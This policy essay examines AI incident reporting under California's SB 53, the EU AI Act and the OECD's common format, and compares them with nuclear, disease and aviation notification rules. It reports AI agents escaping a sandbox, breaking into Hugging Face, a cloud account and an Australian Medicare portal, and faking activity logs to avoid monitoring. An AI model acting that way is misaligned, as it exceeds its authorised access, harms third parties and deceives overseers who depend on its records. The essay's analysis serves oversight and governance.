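The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first prominent test of SB 53, and OpenAI did not have to report it. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Mission Local also reported that SB 53 did not cover similar intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's systems.

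KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the law did not cover the hack. The hack had not killed or injured anyone or caused a catastrophe, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The second reason is too simple, because the exclusion appears only in the law's category on deception and covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

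Later in August, outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which supports an argument that the models deceived OpenAI to avoid its monitoring. Anyone making that argument would still have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and Cal OES has given no sign of accepting it. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

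State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this, but the claim is plausible, because SB 1047 would have required some autonomous behaviour by models to be reported within 72 hours, even if no catastrophe had occurred.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now wants it to be stricter. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal the company published on 21 August. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face hack and probably the Medicare breach. When OpenAI published the proposal, its security team had known about the Medicare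 breach for at least nine days. The company had no duty to report the breach, and it took almost three more weeks to tell Services Australia.

California has acted since then, but perhaps not on this problem. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the governor issued the order on 18 September, and he signed further AI laws by the end of that month. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a team under Scott Singer, still listed getting "sufficient information on serious incidents" to the government among the things California needs to do. The threshold in SB 53 therefore probably remains too high to cover accidents like those of 2026.

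### Warning a victim abroad

Neither law requires a developer to warn a foreign victim. The closest EU provision is Article 20 of the AI Act, which requires a company that corrects a faulty high-risk system to inform its distributors and, in some cases, the organisations using it. The Omnibus has postponed that article too. Article 20 would not have helped Services Australia anyway, because the agency was not using the agent that entered its website.

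SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority "with jurisdiction", and the text does not limit this to American authorities. A developer could therefore comply by calling either the police in the victim's country or the police in San Francisco.

SB 53 also omits foreign governments from the list of bodies that California may send a report to. The federal government is listed and could pass a warning on, but the law does not require it to. The law protects certain employees who take serious safety concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their managers, but it would not protect an employee who told a foreign government about a danger to its citizens.

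A victim abroad can at least report to California. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), invites confidential reports from members of the public and does not limit them to Californians. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it is not required to review those from the public.

Legislators could fix this without a treaty. They could require a developer that discovers its AI system has broken into another system to tell that system's owner, in whatever country, no later than it tells its own regulator. The owner needs to know about the weakness anyway, so this would not reveal hazardous details to anyone who shouldn't have them.

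### The case against mandatory reporting

Companies object that they will have to report the same event many times. In Europe, a hospital software failure can fall under the AI Act as well as medical device, cybersecurity and data protection law. In the United States, New York and Illinois have followed California with their own frontier AI laws, which also include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

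Both the EU and California have tried to reduce duplicate reporting. Article 73 exempts companies from most reports that they already make under equivalent EU rules, and companies under the AI Office's supervision can report once in Brussels instead of separately in each country. California can let a developer comply with SB 53 by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, if the federal government ever adopts one. It cannot do the same with a foreign rule, so a report to Brussels does not satisfy California's requirement. Duplicate reports waste staff time during an emergency, which is a good reason to adopt a single form, though a weak reason to oppose reporting altogether. A common format, such as the OECD's, would let a company reuse most of its answers.

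Legal exposure is a more serious worry. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable, since the statement does not prevent a regulator or an injured person from using the facts in a report. SB 53's reporting section offers no such assurance. It does keep reports from the public, which makes lawsuits less likely but also leaves victims uninformed.

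OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack voluntarily, and California's attorney general then opened an investigation. Another company might conclude that it is safer to stay silent. A legal duty to report would discourage that only if the penalty for not reporting is large enough. In the EU, a company supervised by the AI Office can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to report. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford.

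Regulators may also receive more reports than they can read. This is a real risk under Article 73 because its fundamental rights category is so broad. If a hiring tool discriminated against thousands of applicants, each rejection could in theory be a serious incident, and the authority has only seven days to respond to each report. For large models, the code of practice addresses this by letting companies group similar incidents.

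Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that SB 53's reporting could become a formality, citing the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers must normally file every three months, even if nothing has changed. That criticism is fair for routine paperwork but much less persuasive for accidents. The best-known AI accidents of 2026 led to no compulsory reports to California, so lowering the reporting threshold somewhat is unlikely to overwhelm Cal OES.

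Starting with a short alert would help with overload and legal exposure, because an official can read it in a minute and a company has less to get wrong. Regulators would still need enough staff to follow up. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office is to receive "adequate resources", but the funding is subject to the EU's normal budget process.

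## The OECD's common format for reporting AI incidents

A developer whose AI agent breaks into a foreign computer system may have to report it on separate forms to officials in Brussels, Sacramento and the victim's country. In February 2025 the OECD published a single set of questions that any country could use. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) argues that governments should align their reporting before they build national systems, because changing those systems later would cost more.

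The framework's main purpose is to help countries learn from each other's AI incidents. If officials in Brazil and Japan record the same facts in the same categories, each can search the other's reports for failures like their own. The framework contains no advice on how to respond to an incident, and it does not replace national reporting laws.

### The 29 questions

Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible questions from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal of product recalls, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit. They kept ten questions that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 others they considered essential.

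| Group | Questions | What they cover | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title, description, the AI system's link to the event, who is reporting, date, country, supporting material, system name, developer or deployer | Title, description, link, who is reporting, supporting material |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity, type of harm, amount of harm, any wrongful use | Severity, type of harm |
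| People and planet | 3 | Who was affected, effects on human rights, which OECD principles are at stake | None |
| Economic context | 4 | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, how widely the system is used | None |
| Data and input | 1 | Any link to the training data | None |
| AI model | 3 | Any link to the model, usage rights, interaction between AI systems | None |
| Task and output | 2 | The system's task and how independently it acts | None |
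| Other information | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else | None |

The date, the country, and the names of the system and its developer are all optional. The mandatory answers therefore guarantee only that an alert includes what happened and whom to contact. A report that an AI agent had entered a health website could be complete without specifying whose website or whose agent it was.

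This makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, since a patient harmed by faulty software may not know who made it. But it is a poor minimum standard for governments that want to warn one another.

Perset and colleagues allow countries to make more questions mandatory and to ask companies for further details, such as causes, that only insiders know. But if Brazil requires the developer's name and Japan does not, officials cannot match all the reports from the two countries. Requiring the date, country and developer "if known" would still let patients use the form and would make it more useful to governments.

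The form has two other weaknesses as a tool for reporting accidents. It has no field for the date the developer discovered the event, so a reader could not tell whether a company had reported it after three days or three months. It also asks how to reproduce the incident, which is useful to engineers, but for a break-in the answer could be a working attack method. The framework does not specify who may read which answers, so governments that exchanged these forms would have to agree not to circulate that answer widely until the system's owner had fixed the vulnerability.

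### Who has adopted it

No government appears to have adopted the format, and there is no public sign that any two governments exchange reports in it. The European Commission (2025) comes closest, writing in its draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act that its incident monitoring "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". This is only a statement of intent, and the duty it concerns binds almost nobody yet. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a law firm's guide to AI rules, remarked in 2025 that it "remains to be seen" whether governments would adopt the criteria.

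The OECD has been slow too. It planned to test the format by letting people submit reports to its monitor, but in early December 2026 its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still described the submission process as "currently being developed".

Uptake has probably been slow partly because lawmakers wrote their own definitions into their reporting laws. For example, an incident can count as "serious" on the OECD's form without meeting the test in the EU's AI Act. A company that has completed a report under the EU's code of practice could still copy most of its answers onto the OECD's form. It could not easily do the reverse, because the EU also asks for the chain of events and, later, the root cause.

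### The Medicare breach on the form

The public records of the Medicare breach are good enough to try the seven mandatory questions on it.

| Question | Answer from public records | How secure is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Title | OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare statistics portal | Undisputed |
| Description | In June 2026 an agent researching medical spending exploited a weakness in the portal, retrieved non-public material and wrote to the server | Minor disagreement over whether it wrote one file or several |
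| AI system's link to the incident | Direct cause, perhaps with human error | Open to dispute; OpenAI has most of the evidence |
| Who is reporting | OpenAI as developer, or Services Australia as the agency affected | Undisputed |
| Supporting material | OpenAI's email, the messages released to parliament, the government's review | Incomplete; only OpenAI can supply the agent's full transcript |
| Severity | Hazard, serious hazard or incident | Open to dispute |
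| Type of harm | Public interest or critical infrastructure | A reasonable choice, though nobody has shown actual harm |

Some of this work is already done in the AI Incident Database, where the entry on the breach, number 1707, has a usable title and lists OpenAI as both the developer and the deployer.

The question about the AI system's link to the incident is the hardest to answer. According to Bot Mutiny, the Prime Minister's office blamed "a rogue AI agent", which suggests that the system was the direct cause. On the form, "direct cause" means that the system malfunctioned or gave a wrong output. "Human error" includes inadequate monitoring by an operator, which would fit a company that had no record of the breach for 54 days. A submitter may tick both, but someone at OpenAI could tick only the first, and the report would then describe a fault in the system but no mistake by its operator.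 To check, an investigator would need the agent's instructions, its transcript and some account of what its training had rewarded, all of which OpenAI holds.

On a strict reading of the severity scale, the breach was a hazard, because nobody has shown that it did any harm. But an official could argue that writing to a government server without permission is itself a harm, which would make the breach an incident. "Serious hazard" seems the fairest choice, since an agent able to write to the server could have done much worse. The submitter would still have to name a type of harm, in effect one that had not happened.

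Only OpenAI can answer the optional question about the model's exact version. The date is ambiguous because the form does not specify a time zone.

Until OpenAI wrote to Services Australia in September, nobody outside the company could have answered any of the seven questions. Anyone with the released emails could now answer them all in an hour. The form sets no deadline and does not say where to send it, so it would not have made the warning arrive any sooner.

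### What the OECD's monitor counts

The OECD has not finished its submission process, so its monitor relies on news reports for now. These come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and write a summary of each one they keep. About 1,000 events are processed each day and about ten are kept, although the page that gives these figures also puts the daily number at 30. The models are OpenAI's, which creates a potential conflict of interest when the news is about OpenAI.

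In mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 17,629 incidents and hazards. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monthly count reached 435 at the start of the year, after averaging more than 300 over the preceding months. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission, is much smaller and recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

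The monitor's total includes many entries that are neither accidents nor near misses. Of 17 consecutive entries dated 12 to 14 September, the software labelled eight as hazards. These were warnings by officials and executives, a proposed law, a study about dependence on chatbots, privacy worries about a new Meta product, and two entries on the same call by AI companies' leaders to slow down. A speech about danger does not meet the OECD's own definition of a hazard. The other nine entries, labelled incidents, included a battle between naval drones in the Black Sea, which was harmful but not an accident.

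The monitor can also count one event several times. It adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. At least four entries cover the Hugging Face break-in and its aftermath. The first is the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July. Two more followed on 28 July, one based on news that the agent had also entered a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. The fourth, from 6 August, adds that the agents had attacked OpenAI itself. Each entry contains something new, but a researcher who added them up would count one run of break-ins as four.

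Missing events are a bigger problem, because checking the data does not reveal them. The monitor could not have included the Medicare breach in June, July or August, because no journalist knew about it. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that companies and others never disclose many incidents. Coverage probably also varies by country. The language filter on the OECD monitor's search page offers only Arabic, English, French and German, and a bad translation in a rural clinic is unlikely to make the news in any of those languages.

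For these reasons, a rising count does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number that occur multiplied by the share that become public. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If 5% of incidents became public in 2024 and 10% in 2025, the true number would have fallen from 4,660 to 3,620, a drop of 22%. Nobody knows the real shares, so the true number could also have risen much faster than the recorded one.

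Even with a perfect count of incidents, comparing the safety of two years would require dividing each year's count by how much people used AI that year. Similarly, the regulators of the triage assistant had to check that patients had not used it more. According to the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news, but that proportion would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' share prices.

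The monitor is more useful for seeing which problems journalists are noticing. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is growing or shrinking. An official can use that to decide what to look into, but still depends on someone at a company to report an event inside the company's own computers.

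### What makes people report

Whether someone fills in the form depends largely on the rules around it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine American industries where mistakes can kill, including medicine, railways, dams and pesticides. They found that a reporting system can help an industry learn from its mistakes or help a government punish them, but few systems do both well. People who expect a fine will not volunteer what they did wrong. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments with both aims may need two systems.

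Mandatory reporting works best for serious harm that is hard to hide. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the main American database for faulty medical products. They also cite Kesari (2023), which found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful.

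Companies exploit gaps in such laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not disclose breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole received 13% fewer complaints about data breaches. American car makers similarly used vague rules to tell the road safety regulator that certain faults were not safety defects, and one of them later recalled its cars for those faults. California's threshold for reporting AI incidents is clearer than those rules were, but it is so high that companies have not needed a loophole to avoid reporting.

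A mandate that covers only serious harm misses most of the incidents an industry could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Voluntary systems can collect the harmless cases if companies want to take part. America's confidential system for airline staff has done this successfully for decades, but when the railway regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because they compete fiercely and already hold back details of their models and training data.

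The choice of who may report also affects what officials learn. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. This suggests that many complaints about AI will reach the hospital or business that uses a model but not its developer, let alone a regulator abroad. Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. These reports help the provider learn, but a foreign government benefits only if the provider passes them on.

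Employees may know the most about an incident, and they have the most to lose by reporting it. Fear of retaliation is one of the main reasons that individuals stay silent, and Wei and Heim found that it persists even when reporting is anonymous. Investigators also cannot go back to an anonymous reporter with questions. Confidential reporting, in which the recipient knows the name but does not pass it on, avoids that problem if people trust the recipient. It protects developers less than it protects employees, because few companies run agents capable of breaking into a government portal, and a reader could often guess the company from the description alone.

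Companies would be more guarded in reports that the public could read. A reasonable compromise is to publish the basic facts and keep the technical evidence confidential for a fixed period, though victims should get more information than the public does.

It matters who receives a report because recipients have different powers. A regulator can order a company to fix its product, which makes reporting to it more useful but also more frightening. A body with no power to punish will receive more admissions but has to persuade others to act. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes have reason not to invite reports, because a long list of failures reflects badly on them.

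Having many recipients also complicates reporting. Twenty-two American federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements to report cyber incidents. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center offers a simpler model, with a single contact point that takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies and forwards each to the right agency. OpenAI had no such contact point for its warning to Services Australia.

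How much people disclose depends most on whether their reports can be used for enforcement. In a survey of healthcare workers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. Wei and Heim warn that companies may also keep fewer records if they expect them to appear in a lawsuit, which would leave investigators with fewer logs to examine. A law that punished developers on the basis of their own logs would therefore also need to require them to keep those logs.

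Reporting an accident should not protect a company from all punishment. If it did, companies would have less reason to prevent accidents. A better rule would bar prosecutors from using a company's own report as evidence against it but let them prove the case by other means. This would also ease the conflict in Australia between encouraging disclosure and creating a new criminal offence.

The evidence favours two channels for reporting AI accidents. Developers would have to send a short alert about any serious event or unauthorised entry to a single official address, and would be penalised if they did not. They could voluntarily report near misses, such as the Medicare agent's failed attempt on the health statistics institute, to a body that cannot punish anyone. Much of the evidence comes from surveys and from industries with stronger unions or fewer competitors than AI has, and all nine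 cases are American. Wei and Heim did not compare the costs of reporting with its benefits. A government could start with the mandatory alert, which depends least on companies' goodwill, and see whether companies use the voluntary channel before spending much on it.

### Company reports and the safety institutes

Information about AI safety is already shared voluntarily through two international channels. The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has used a questionnaire to collect companies' accounts of how they follow the code, and it based its first analysis on submissions from 20 organisations. These accounts cover risk assessment, transparency and the handling of incidents, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.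 Further analyses have used responses to the second version of the questionnaire, including the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, which covers how organisations control their AI agents.

The Hiroshima reports describe a company's incident procedures, not its accidents. Readers can use them to compare what companies promise to do when an agent escapes its containment, and later to hold companies to those promises. But a company could describe its procedures well and still fail to tell a foreign government about a breach.

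The other channel is the international network of government AI safety institutes, which began in 2024 with ten members, including Australia, Japan, Kenya, the European Union, Britain and the United States. The institutes mainly share methods for testing models and have run joint tests, for example to see whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. In December 2025 the institutes renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

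When governments agreed to form the network, Britain said that members would also monitor AI harms and safety incidents. There is no public evidence that they routinely send one another live reports, and no published account of the Medicare breach mentions a foreign institute warning Australia's institute. The institutes employ people who can read an agent's transcript, so it would make sense to send them incident reports. Just Security's proposal for a network that exchanges incident data would give them a new task. They could use the OECD's form for this if they made the date, country and developer mandatory.

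## What nuclear, disease and aviation rules show

The OECD's form has no deadline and no designated recipient. Governments long ago set both for reports of nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and air crashes, which also cross borders. The country that knows most about such an event may have reasons to keep quiet, and each set of rules handles this differently.

### Nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 am on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government warned nobody abroad. On Monday morning a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Staff first suspected a leak at Forsmark. Swedish scientists used the mix of radioactive substances and the wind direction to trace the contamination to the Soviet Union. Officials in Moscow at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of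 no accident. Soviet television announced it at nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

The delay mattered for health because iodine tablets protect the thyroid best when taken before exposure or within a few hours of it. Poland could not start giving iodine to children until 29 April.

No treaty had required Moscow to warn its neighbours. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy, had published voluntary guidelines on such warnings in 1985. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It applies when an accident at a reactor, fuel plant, waste site or similar facility releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

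The country responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then "promptly" send whatever it knows about the cause, the contents and height of the release, the weather, its radiation measurements and the protective steps it has taken, and keep this information up to date. The IAEA must pass the alert on at once, including to affected countries that have not joined the convention. Every member must name a contact point that is available around the clock. OpenAI lacked such a contact point when it wrote to Services Australia.

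The convention leaves a good deal to the country that had the accident:

- "Forthwith" has no number of hours attached.
- The country itself judges whether a release could be significant for its neighbours, and the text gives no level of radiation.
- Nuclear weapons are not on the list of covered activities. Article 3 says only that countries "may" report other accidents, although the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would.
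- A country can supply the detailed information in confidence, which limits what the recipients may do with it.
- Nobody has a right to inspect the site. Countries can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, but any country can opt out of this when it joins.

In practice, other countries' radiation monitors are the check on dishonesty. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur naturally. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant called Mayak. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no country ever reported an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger anyone, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if the material was its own. Outsiders found the release and its approximate origin without Russia's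 help, but could not establish the cause.

### Disease outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a more precise trigger. Under the WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), which bind almost every country, officials who learn of a worrying outbreak have to answer four questions:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
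- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country must notify the WHO if it answers "yes" to at least two of the questions. It must also report any single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, without going through the questions. The procedure is crude, but an official can complete it before anyone knows what the disease is. The likely reaction of other governments also counts as a reason to report, so a country is asked to come forward when doing so may harm it most.

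The WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* gives a country 24 hours to notify the WHO of an event, counted from when the country assesses it. Countries are supposed to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so three days can pass after the news reaches the national authorities before they notify the WHO. The delay is longer if a local hospital or official is slow to report the event. For a disease that is always notifiable, the UK government gives its officials 24 hours from confirmation to notify the WHO, and they need the health department's approval first. If they strongly suspect a case but have no laboratory result, they may discuss it with the WHO informally.

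After the first notice, the country must keep sending details such as laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and the measures it has taken. The WHO generally does not circulate this information widely until it has declared an international emergency, it has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries, or one of a few similar conditions is met. A government can therefore report early without immediately informing every other country.

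Article 9 also lets the WHO act on reports from sources other than the government of the country concerned, such as doctors, journalists and other countries, and keep the source's name secret in justified cases. The WHO must ask the country concerned to verify the report, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the country refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share the information it has with other governments when the risk is great enough.

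The WHO used this procedure at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 its staff noticed a statement on the website of Wuhan's health authority and a post about the outbreak on ProMED, a mailing list for disease specialists. The WHO asked China for verification on 1 January 2020 and received an answer on 3 January, after the deadline. The regulations contain no penalty for a late answer. But the WHO could begin its inquiry without waiting for a government to report the outbreak, because it was allowed to act on public reports.

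Governments amended the regulations in 2024. WHO (2024) sent them the new text that September, and it took effect a year later for the countries that had not rejected it. The main additions are a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency", a committee to help countries carry out the rules, and funding arrangements. The version of Article 6 published by the Council of the European Union still gives countries 24 hours to report an event after assessing it. Negotiators spent two years on the amendments but did not add a penalty for late reporting or a right for WHO to enter a country uninvited. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, mainly over sovereignty.

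### What South Africa got for reporting Omicron

South Africa reported a new variant of the Covid-19 virus to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Its scientists had found it within days of noticing unusual test results in Gauteng province, and colleagues in Botswana had found it too. They announced it publicly on 25 November, and the WHO named it Omicron the next day.

Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries on the evening of the 25th. The European Union, the United States and many others followed within days. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa" for its skill in genetic sequencing. They also threatened deliveries of the chemicals that the country's laboratories needed to keep tracking the variant.

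Governments had reason to impose travel bans, because they did not yet know whether vaccines would work against Omicron, and delaying its spread by even a week might have given them time to distribute booster doses. But Dutch scientists soon found the variant in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported it. The bans therefore applied to the countries that had looked for the variant but not to others where it was already present. Britain removed all the African countries from its list after three weeks, when Omicron was already spreading fast at home.

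The regulations were meant to prevent this. They require a government that blocks travellers to give the WHO its health reasons within 48 hours and to restrict travel no more than it reasonably needs to. The WHO advised against blanket bans and warned that they discouraged countries from sharing data, but it could not enforce its advice. One episode cannot show how many outbreaks governments have since kept quiet, but any health minister who watched it would have learned that reporting an outbreak quickly can lose a country its tourist season.

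AI developers learned a similar lesson when OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and an official investigation followed. Some consequences for OpenAI were fair, because its own agents did the damage, whereas South Africa had only found a virus. A government reporting a dangerous flaw in a model built in its country would be in a position closer to South Africa's. Other countries might ban all its AI exports, including products without the flaw. An agreement on AI accidents would need to address this risk, for instance by requiring governments to limit any ban to the affected model and to lift it once the developer has fixed the problem.

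### Air crashes

Aviation has by far the most detailed rules. They form Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The current edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (ICAO, 2024), defines an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft suffers major structural damage, or the aircraft goes missing. A "serious incident" is an event that had a high probability of becoming an accident, and ICAO notes that the difference between the two "lies only in the result". Countries must also investigate serious incidents when the aircraft weighs more than 2.25 tonnes.

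Suppose a jet built in Brazil, registered in Ireland and leased to a Kenyan airline crashes in Japan. Japan runs the investigation because the accident happened there. It must notify Brazil, Ireland, Kenya and ICAO "with a minimum of delay". The notice covers the aircraft, its operator, the time and place, the casualties, the damage, any dangerous cargo and how to reach the chief investigator at any hour. Japan must send it even if some of these details are missing.

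Brazil, Ireland and Kenya can then each appoint a representative. They may visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and attend the meetings where investigators discuss the cause. Engineers from the Brazilian manufacturer can come as advisers to Brazil's representative. This brings in the people who know the aircraft best, while Japan stays in control of the investigation. If French passengers died, France can send an expert, who has fewer rights but may visit the site and must be given the final report.

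Under Annex 13, an investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability", and it is kept separate from any court case. To make witnesses more willing to talk, the annex also protects certain records, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, private medical information and the investigators' own opinions. A country may release them for another purpose, such as a trial, only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. The final report can quote protected material where it helps explain the accident, but cannot name the people involved.

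This protection has become harder to maintain. In 2026, America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published images of sound frequencies from the cockpit recorder of a UPS cargo plane that had crashed in Kentucky. American law forbids it to release the audio. WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* describes how a man with no knowledge of audio used AI tools to turn the images back into sound in about ten minutes. Others posted their versions online. The NTSB then temporarily took down the public files of all its investigations, including thousands unrelated to the crash. An AI developer that publishes charts or summaries of an agent's transcript runs the same risk, because a file that looks harmless may contain enough information to reconstruct what the developer removed.

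The investigating country should publish its final report within twelve months if possible. If it cannot, it must issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. Anyone who receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to say what they will do about it or why they will do nothing. Investigators must send urgent recommendations abroad without waiting for the final report.

Many countries do not complete aviation accident reports as the rules require. In a study of investigations from 2019 to 2023, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that they had done so for only 63% of reports. The share ranged from 81% in Russia and its neighbours to 19% in Africa, where investigators are often short of money and equipment. Stovold, Wilson and Bond (2026), in *Silence as Risk*, cite a slightly different IATA figure, that 57% of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 led to a published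 final report. They blame the missing reports above all on criminal proceedings, followed by national security, governments that would have to investigate their own agencies, shortage of resources and fear of embarrassment.

### A crash China has not explained

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 fell from cruising height into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. China's regulator published a few short updates, which reported no faults in the aircraft before take-off and no dangerous weather. The last appeared in March 2024, and *Four years after deadly China Eastern plane crash, investigators offer no answers* (Hall, 2026) reports that the regulator published nothing on the next two anniversaries. Annual statements are a binding standard under Annex 13, so China had to publish them unless it had formally declared an exception. *Chinese authorities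 accused of cover-up over China Eastern crash* (Insurance Business), citing The Times, reports that the regulator has said disclosure could endanger national security and social stability.

But the NTSB also had a copy of the flight data, because the plane and its engines were American and it had taken part in the investigation. On 1 May 2026 it released a report on the data in response to a public records request. According to an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal, the report showed that someone had cut off the fuel to both engines and that the controls had moved back and forth as though two people were fighting over them. A former American investigator thought it could have been a pilot's suicide but did not consider the data conclusive. The voice recording might settle the question, but the NTSB left its release to China.

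The NTSB's release seems to conflict with Annex 13, which forbids countries to publish such material without the investigating country's consent. But American law requires the NTSB to release its records of a foreign investigation when the final report appears or two years after the accident, whichever comes first. That seems a reasonable compromise, because it gives the investigating country time to work undisturbed but prevents it from keeping the findings secret indefinitely. The NTSB had records to release only because Annex 13 gives the country of manufacture rights in the investigation.

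If a pilot did crash the plane deliberately, airlines elsewhere had reason to look again at pilots' mental health and at who is left alone in the cockpit. Because of China's silence, they learned of the evidence four years late, apart from a newspaper leak in May 2022. National security can justify withholding some facts about a crash, such as the position of a missile battery, but it is difficult to see how it justifies withholding facts about an airliner's fuel switches.

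ICAO amended its rules on accident investigations in March 2026, partly because some governments had halted investigations or never published the results. The amendment, which takes effect in November 2028, tells governments to give their investigators unrestricted access to evidence. It also suggests that a government with a conflict of interest hand the investigation to another country or invite ICAO to observe. Stovold and colleagues point out that the amendment contains no sanctions.

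### How an AI accident differs

The table sets the three systems side by side and asks what a similar rule would have meant for the Medicare breach.

| | Nuclear accident | Disease outbreak | Air crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | Two "yes" answers out of four, or one of four listed diseases | Death, serious injury, major damage or a missing aircraft, and some near misses |
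| Deadline for first notice | "Forthwith" | 24 hours from assessment | "With a minimum of delay" |
| First notice contains | What, when and where | The event and any health measures | Aircraft, operator, time, place, casualties, damage, contact |
| Goes to | The IAEA and countries at risk | The WHO | Countries of registry, operator, design and manufacture; usually ICAO |
| Outside check | Other countries' radiation monitors | Unofficial reports that the WHO asks the country to verify | Foreign investigators with access to the evidence |
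| Medicare breach under a similar rule | Unclear: it crossed a border, but was it significant? | Notify: it was unusual, and the agent had entered other systems | Probably a near miss to investigate |

The disease procedure works best because its criteria include novelty and spread as well as harm. Its time limits total 72 hours, so a duty modelled on them would have led to a warning almost four weeks earlier. None of the three deadlines would have helped before OpenAI discovered the breach.

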